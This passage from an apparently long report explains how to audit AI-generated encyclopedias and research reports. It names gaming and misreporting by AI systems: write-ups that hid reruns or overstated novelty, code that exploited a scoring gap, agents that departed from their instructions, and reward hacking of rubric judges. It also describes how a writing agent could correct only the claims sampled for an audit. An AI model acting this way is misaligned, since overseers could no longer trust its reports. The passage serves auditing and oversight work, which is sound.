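A corpus can also omit whole topics, and how serious the omissions look depends on which list of topics it is checked against. At launch, Grokipedia had about 12 percent as many articles as English Wikipedia, but the Wikipedia versions of those articles received roughly 69 percent of Wikipedia's page views that month. Grokipedia covered 89 percent of the 20,000 most-edited Wikipedia pages when Yasseri and Mohammadi compared the two. Readers would rarely have noticed a gap unless they were researching something like an obscure village, which usually had no article.

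### Reports that contradict each other

Suppose one report states that engineers renewed the deck of the Harrow Bridge in 1978, and another gives 1987. Each may cite a document that supports its date, so both can pass a support check, but at least one date is wrong and comparing the two reports doesn't show which.

Finding such pairs by comparing everything with everything is impractical. Two million claims form about 2 trillion pairs, and a system that judged 1,000 pairs a second would need 63 years. The auditor therefore groups the claims first:

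1. Extract each claim and store it with its subject, date, place, units and source.
2. Put claims about the same subject in one group.
3. Have an AI judge compare the pairs within each group.
4. Have a person look at the pairs that the judge flags.

With 40,000 groups of 50 claims, step 3 involves 49 million pairs, or about 14 hours of work at the same speed.

Grouping misses any contradiction between claims that end up in different groups. One report might call the bridge by its old name, or refer only to "the county's longest crossing". Grokipedia's two entries touching on Adair show how grouping can both miss a real contradiction and report a false one. If software groups claims by entry title, it never compares the journalist's real career with the invented one in which he played minor league baseball for 19 years. If it groups them by the name "Bill Adair", it mixes two real people and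 may report a conflict between correct claims about each. Placing every claim in several groups, for instance by name, place and cited source, recovers some of the missed pairs. The auditor can estimate how many contradictions are still missed by planting some under varied names and counting how many the search finds.

The stored dates and units matter because many apparent contradictions are only differences in date or unit. For example, a bridge can carry 12,000 vehicles a day in 2019 and 15,000 in 2024. Even a judge that rarely mistakes such differences for contradictions will raise many false flags across 49 million pairs. If 30,000 of those pairs are real contradictions, and the judge flags 80 percent of them and 0.1 percent of the rest, it will raise 24,000 correct flags and about 49,000 false ones.

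An auditor who wants only the rate of contradiction can do much less work by searching the whole corpus for conflicts with a random sample of claims. Semnani and colleagues at Stanford (2025) did this for English Wikipedia in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, using an AI search tool and human review. They estimated that at least 3.3 percent of its facts contradict another, and the true rate may be higher because the search can miss conflicts. At the same rate, 66,000 claims in the hypothetical corpus would contradict another, so finding some contradictions doesn't show that a corpus is worse than human writing.

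### Many reports, one source

Agreement between reports can mislead as much as contradiction. If 40 reports repeat a figure from one bad web page, they look like 40 confirmations, and a contradiction search finds nothing. If a 41st report has the right figure, the search flags the disagreement, and an editor who sides with the majority will replace the only correct claim.

Agents are prone to this common-source error because they may run similar searches and rely on the most prominent results, and the pages they find may be copies of one another. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grokipedia's entry on an Indian power station contains the same mistake, "Commissioned on 1996", as Wikipedia's, although it carries no notice crediting Wikipedia. A report that cites both encyclopedias for a fact about the station may have only one source.

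The same study found that Grokipedia also cites the model itself, with 1,050 links to conversations with the Grok chatbot. One link, cited near the start of the entry on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister, leads to a chat in which a user asks Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. Mehdizadeh and colleagues found 269 citations to Grokipedia itself in 29 of 1,000 articles from September 2026, and none in 69 articles from November 2025. This is weak evidence of a change, because even at the later rate a sample of 69 would contain no self-citing articles about 13 percent of the time.

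Grokipedia's material then spreads through other companies' models. GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia nine times in a test of more than a dozen questions, according to The Guardian's *Latest ChatGPT model uses Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source, tests reveal*. DiResta and Robertson mention a March 2026 analysis in which AI systems cited Grokipedia roughly 356,000 times and Wikipedia about 25 million times.

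To tell how well supported a repeated claim is, an auditor has to trace each cited page's information back to its origin and count the independent origins. Shared wording, typos and odd figures suggest copying. If 40 reports cite 12 pages for a figure, and nine of those pages took it from one press release, the figure has at most four independent origins.

The auditor should also rank sources by how many claims depend on them and check the most used ones first. Suppose a single faulty page is the source of 3,000 wrong claims in 400 reports. A random sample of 1,000 claims would include only one or two of them on average, and a support check would pass them. An auditor who spent an hour checking the page itself could expose all 3,000.

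The same index of sources and claims shows what to recheck when a page changes. Nina Jankowicz, who researches disinformation, told the Guardian that a news outlet had printed an invented quotation from her. The outlet removed it at her request, but AI models kept attributing it to her for some time.

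## Overseeing a writing agent while it works

An auditor who has only the finished reports must work out where each claim came from. If the system saved its notes and drafts, the auditor can find the step where an error entered, and an operator can sometimes stop the error at that step. Saved records also let software check some kinds of claims across the whole corpus. But a writing agent that gets feedback from a check can learn to pass it without becoming more accurate.

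### How agents make a long report

*SearchArt* (2026) describes a Huawei pipeline that divides the work much like other systems for long reports. A planner searches the web and opens pages with a tool that summarizes each one for a particular goal. The system stores the full pages, but the planner works mainly from the summaries. It drafts an outline with citations, looks for gaps and searches again until the outline has enough support. The system then resets its working context and drafts the chapters in parallel. Each chapter's writer receives only the user's request, its own part of the outline and the evidence cited there. A final step merges the chapters and smooths the style, and ordinary code builds the reference list from stored records.

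Every handover can lose or change information:

| Handover | Example of what can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Page to summary | A qualifier drops out because it didn't seem relevant to the goal |
| Summaries to outline | A finding from one source ends up with another source's citation |
| Outline to chapters | Two chapters give different figures for the same quantity, since neither writer sees the other's draft |
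| Chapters to merged report | New wording changes a claim, but the old citation stays |

An early error can also affect everything after it. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) calls it "propagation hallucination" when a later step builds on something an earlier step invented. More searching gives the agent more material to condense, which fits Onweller and colleagues' finding that support fell at greater search depth.

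Merging is risky because a model may damage text that it was only supposed to rearrange. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on documents from 52 kinds of professional work. They gave the models pairs of edits in which the second undid the first, so a perfect editor would return the original document. In one pair, the model split an accounting ledger into a file for each expense category, then merged the files back in date order. On average, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had lost or corrupted about 5 percent of the content after one pair and 25 percent after ten. Tools for editing files and running code did not help the four models tested with them.

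These edits were large restructurings, often of specialised formats such as music notation, so the 25 percent figure does not predict the damage to a merged research report. But most of the damage came from a few severe errors, which someone skimming the result could easily miss. An operator can guard against this by having software compare every number, name and citation before and after the merge.

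Running notes have a similar weakness. Wan and Chen (2026) studied stories of up to 100,000 words in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*. When a model rewrites a single summary of the story after each chapter, details that seemed minor disappear and exact facts can change unnoticed. Their system instead keeps separate entries for characters, past events and unresolved plot points, and edits them one at a time. In 10,000-word stories by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, there were 6.4 contradictions per 10,000 words with this system and 9.2 with a running summary. There was no improvement with GPT-5.6 Luna.

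Wan and Chen also found that AI judges overlook contradictions in very long texts. For one early version of their system, the measured rate of contradictions was about 40 percent lower in 50,000-word stories than in 20,000-word ones, and fell by a similar proportion again at 100,000 words, although the writing had not improved. They therefore had the judge look for errors only in roughly the last 10,000 words, using the earlier text as evidence. An auditor with 15,000-word reports could likewise have a judge examine each report in parts.

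### Finding the step that introduced an error

To trace an error to the agent that made it, Hirsch and colleagues compare each agent's output with what that agent received. Comparing a finished sentence with its sources doesn't show which agent got it wrong. For each sentence in the output, an AI judge looks for supporting passages in the agent's inputs and records a hallucination if they don't fully support it. If they do, the judge checks whether the passages had citations and whether the sentence kept them. An agent that accurately repeats a false note passes this test, because the fault lies with the agent that wrote the note.

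They applied the method to three open-source systems, using 20 questions from *DeepResearch Bench*. In one system, Nvidia's AI-Q, searchers retrieve and condense web pages, researchers write notes from the results, and an orchestrator assembles the report.

| Part of AI-Q | Outputs with a mistake | Share of final-report errors |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher, extracts from one page | 3.8% | 0% |
| Searcher, summaries of several pages | 62.0% | 0.4% |
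| Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |

Agents that summarized a single document made the fewest mistakes in all three systems. In MS-Agent, 0.9 percent of the sentences in these summaries contained a mistake, compared with 14.9 percent in TrajectoryKit, which runs on a smaller model.

About 31 percent of the errors in AI-Q's final reports were hallucinations, and the share was nearly the same among errors that arose at the orchestrator. The rest were citation faults, such as leaving out a citation supplied in the researcher's note.

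The researcher makes mistakes more than twice as often as the orchestrator, but two things help explain the orchestrator's 84.7 percent. Many of the researcher's sentences never reach the report, and the tracing starts at the final report and stops at the first agent that fails its test. If a researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the tracing attributes the error only to the orchestrator.

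The automatic method matched human labels on 76 percent of 50 sentences, all from AI-Q. The 95 percent interval is 63 to 86 percent, so the shares in the table are less exact than they look.

A false claim can enter a report with citations to real pages that don't support it. In one case, a search tool summarised several pages about the US Space Force and added that a new office would put its tracking data into shared databases. None of the pages contained this claim. The researcher repeated it with the web addresses the tool had supplied, and the orchestrator put it in the report with links to real articles. Checking the tool's summary against the pages could have caught the error before the researcher repeated it.

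Hirsch and colleagues then tried two simple changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One replaced the researchers' notes with extracts from the pages they cited. The other told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% |
| Added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% |

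Both changes raised recall by about 5 points and left a separate score for report quality almost unchanged. The recall figures have standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so the gain could be due to chance. A question-by-question comparison would be more precise, since all versions answered the same 50 questions, but the published figures don't include one. Both changes need so few resources that they are worth trying anyway.

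Checking individual sentences won't reveal that an agent has drifted from its task. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes research runs of up to six days in which agents departed from their instructions and failed to back out of dead ends. During a long run, an overseer should periodically compare the agent's current plan with the original request.

### Evidence chains

An evidence chain is the recorded path from a claim back to the source passage, data or code it rests on. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that creates these chains as it writes research papers. Google presented the system in July 2026 as the Science One Framework.

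The system starts from two to four papers, follows their citation links in Semantic Scholar and reads up to 100 papers in full. It cites only papers it has retrieved. Before writing any prose, it makes a draft in which every factual claim has a tag pointing to a stored item, such as a line in an experiment log. Software checks that each item exists and that reported scores match the stored ones. A model then looks for contradictions and exaggeration.

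Turning this draft into prose can introduce new errors, so a verifier compares each claim with its tagged item. For a citation, an AI judge compares the claim with the cited paper's abstract. The system rewrites or removes claims that fail, and publishes the finished paper only when no serious violations remain. It also removes the tags, so an auditor should ask for the tagged draft as well.

Meng and colleagues also built an audit that reruns the code to see whether it reproduces the reported score, looks for code that breaks the rules of the task, searches for every reference, and compares the paper's description of its method with the code. They applied it to 75 papers from five systems, which all used Gemini 3.1 Pro and had each tackled five computing problems three times.

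| System | Score reproduced | Code broke task rules | References not found | Method matched code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |

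DeepScientist had 42 phantom references, 21 percent of its total. Both it and AI-Researcher wrote references from memory. Sakana AI's AI Scientist-v2 had no phantom references because it retrieves its references, as ScientistOne does, so retrieval can solve this problem without the rest of the evidence chain. AutoResearchClaw's three phantom references were the same faulty entry, repeated in three papers, from a hand-written list that came with the software. ScientistOne had none, but by the rule of three its true rate could still be up to about 0.9 percent.

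The last column shows what can happen when the agent writing the paper doesn't know what the code does. AutoResearchClaw writes its code and its papers in separate phases. One of its papers described an elaborate scheduling method that the code did not contain. Another reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the system had presented an internal measure as the official score. (AI Scientist-v2's results for breaking task rules and for matching method to code are a poor basis for comparison, because its search procedure did not suit these tasks.)

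The same team designed ScientistOne and the audit, so it's unsurprising that the system does well on the properties the audit measures. The team also doesn't know how many failures the audit missed, though the paper discloses one. Code in one ScientistOne run exploited a gap in a task's scoring by changing the order of table columns, but only one of five AI judges flagged it, so the run's paper counted as clean. Counting it as a failure would make the result one in 15.

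ScientistOne had one mismatch between method and code. The paper it wrote described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but the code was a fixed routing procedure that never called one. Google's announcement, *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), gives this phrase as an example of errors by the rival systems, while the paper describing ScientistOne reports it only for ScientistOne. A reader who relied on the announcement would therefore attribute the failure to the wrong systems. Checking the announcement against that paper would catch the mistake.

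The audit tests only whether references exist, and ScientistOne's own verifier reads abstracts, so a citation can pass even if the full article contradicts the claim. Conclusions are even harder to check. Kosmos also cites code or papers for its statements, yet scientists judged about a fifth of those statements inaccurate.

### What a machine can check in full

Software can check some claims by fixed rules, without an AI judge. It can run these checks on every claim of that kind in the corpus, so the results have no sampling error. They still leave questions for a person:

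| Claim | What software can confirm | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim quotation | The exact words appear in the saved source | Whether the context changes their meaning |
| Calculated figure | The saved code and data give the same figure | Whether the data and method suit the question |
| Formal proof | Every step follows from the stated assumptions | Whether the theorem means what the report says |

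For example, a source might contain the sentence "We found no evidence that the drug shrinks tumours." A report that quotes only "the drug shrinks tumours" would pass the first check.

Automatically checking numbers against logs raises false alarms and can miss small errors. Meng and colleagues compared 639 numerical claims in ScientistOne's papers with the log lines that the claims' tags pointed to, and 627 matched. Only two to four of the 12 failures were real errors. Most were mistakes by the checking software, which for instance treated the "80" in "80GB GPU" as an experimental result. If each of the 2 million claims in the hypothetical corpus contained one number and the same rates applied, a person would have to review about 38,000 flags to find some 6,000 to 13,000 errors. The check also allowed a difference of 5 percent, so a report could give 83 where the log had 80 and still pass.

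Formal proofs allow the strictest check. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step is valid, and Ding and colleagues contrast this with systems in which a model judges its own output. But the program can't check whether the theorem matches what the report's author meant. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Lean would accept a proof that *a* − *b* is never negative for natural numbers *a* and *b*. If a report restated this theorem in plain English, the claim would be false for ordinary subtraction, even though the proof is correct. Someone who knows both the subject and the formal language has to compare the theorem with the report's wording.

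A report can also mislead when all its figures are genuine. In an experiment for Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a new way of training models. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances to look good by luck. Their transcripts show they recognised this would inflate their scores, but Fable's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and Sol's left them out. Both also exaggerated their methods' novelty. Owen and Bye conclude that the write-ups were not directly untrue, but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known or both. An auditor with the run logs could count the reruns, but would still need to know the field to judge whether a method was new.

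### Writers that learn to pass the check

Developers often train a model by having an AI judge score its answers and reinforcing those that score well. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias (such as a preference for longer answers) and random error. Training raises the score in whatever way is easiest, so it can increase the bias and leave quality unchanged.

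*QuarkMedSearch* (2026) describes a medical search agent trained with a score for correct answers and a small bonus for correct formatting. Formatting improved steadily, but correctness fluctuated with no clear trend. Both improved when only correct answers could earn the formatting bonus.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect on medical and scientific answers. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with an AI checker that marked each answer against a list of criteria. Three stronger models from different companies also graded the answers, but their grades played no part in the training. At regular intervals, the team looked at criteria the checker had just begun to credit and calculated how many of these all three outside judges rejected:

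| Checker used in training | Subject | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Medicine | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Science | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

A typical error was to credit an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak checker improved at first, then lost a quarter of its gain while the checker's scores kept rising. Models two and four times the size showed the same pattern in medicine.

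A stronger checker reduced the problem, but it could reward only what the criteria covered. Judges who used the criteria preferred the model trained with the strong checker, while judges who rated each answer as a whole preferred the original model. Training had made the answers more complete but less concise and less often factually correct. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect this happened because most criteria rewarded including something, which encouraged longer answers with more claims. A client who grades reports by the number of topics or citations could get the same result.

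Revision can have a similar effect without any training. Suppose 5 percent of the 2 million claims are wrong, and a judge accepts 98 percent of correct claims and 30 percent of wrong ones. It rejects 70,000 wrong claims and 38,000 correct ones, and the writing agent revises each until the judge accepts it. If the agent corrects half of the 70,000 and only rewords the other half, 65,000 wrong claims remain, including the 30,000 that the judge accepted the first time. The revision has removed more than a third of the errors, but the judge now accepts every claim. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with the judge's old rates would give an impossible error rate of about −3 percent.

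Repeated attempts also let some errors through by luck. In *SearchArt*, an agent can check how well its evidence supports an answer, and may give the answer only if it scores above 90 out of 100. Otherwise it searches further or declines to answer. A wrong answer therefore gets several chances to pass, as a bad corpus does when its owner keeps drawing new samples for an audit. The check is still useful during writing, but the final score is not independent evidence that the answer is right.

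### Keeping the final check independent

The operator should freeze the text before anyone draws the audit sample. If the writing agent can still edit the text after the draw, it may correct only the sampled claims. The sample would then look perfect, although the corpus had barely improved. The auditor can prevent this by saving a dated copy, recording its digital fingerprint and choosing the random numbers afterwards. If the text is revised later, the auditor needs to draw a new sample.

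The final checker should be one whose verdicts the writer has never received, because a checker is no longer independent once its verdicts go back to the writer. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses such a checker to detect when a model is adapting to its training judge. It grades the same answers with both that judge and a stronger one from another model family, and tracks the gap between their scores. A constant gap may just mean that one judge is more lenient, but a widening gap suggests that the model is learning the training judge's preferences. The same comparison would work for successive versions of a corpus. The new judge may miss some of the same errors as the old one, so people still need to check a random sample.

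Checkers should also be tested on fresh samples, because developers can tune them too closely to a small test set. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an AI judge agreed with human labels on 80 percent of the 15 cases used to tune it, but on 51.9 percent of the full set of 54. These figures fit 12 of 15 and 28 of 54, which would mean the judge agreed on only 16 of the other 39 cases, or 41 percent.

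*SearchArt* tests each update to its training auditor on resolved failures, new adversarial cases and normal runs. The developers reverse the update unless the auditor catches at least 95 percent of the bad cases, wrongly flags fewer than 5 percent of the normal runs and performs almost as well as the previous version. Retesting on old failures checks whether the auditor can still catch them, but measuring how it performs on new material requires cases that weren't used in the tuning.

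If a client wanted an independent error rate after each of five revisions, checking 1,000 new claims each time would take about 830 hours in total. Reusing the first sample would save most of that work, but after the first revision the measured error rate might reflect only how well the agent had corrected those 1,000 claims.
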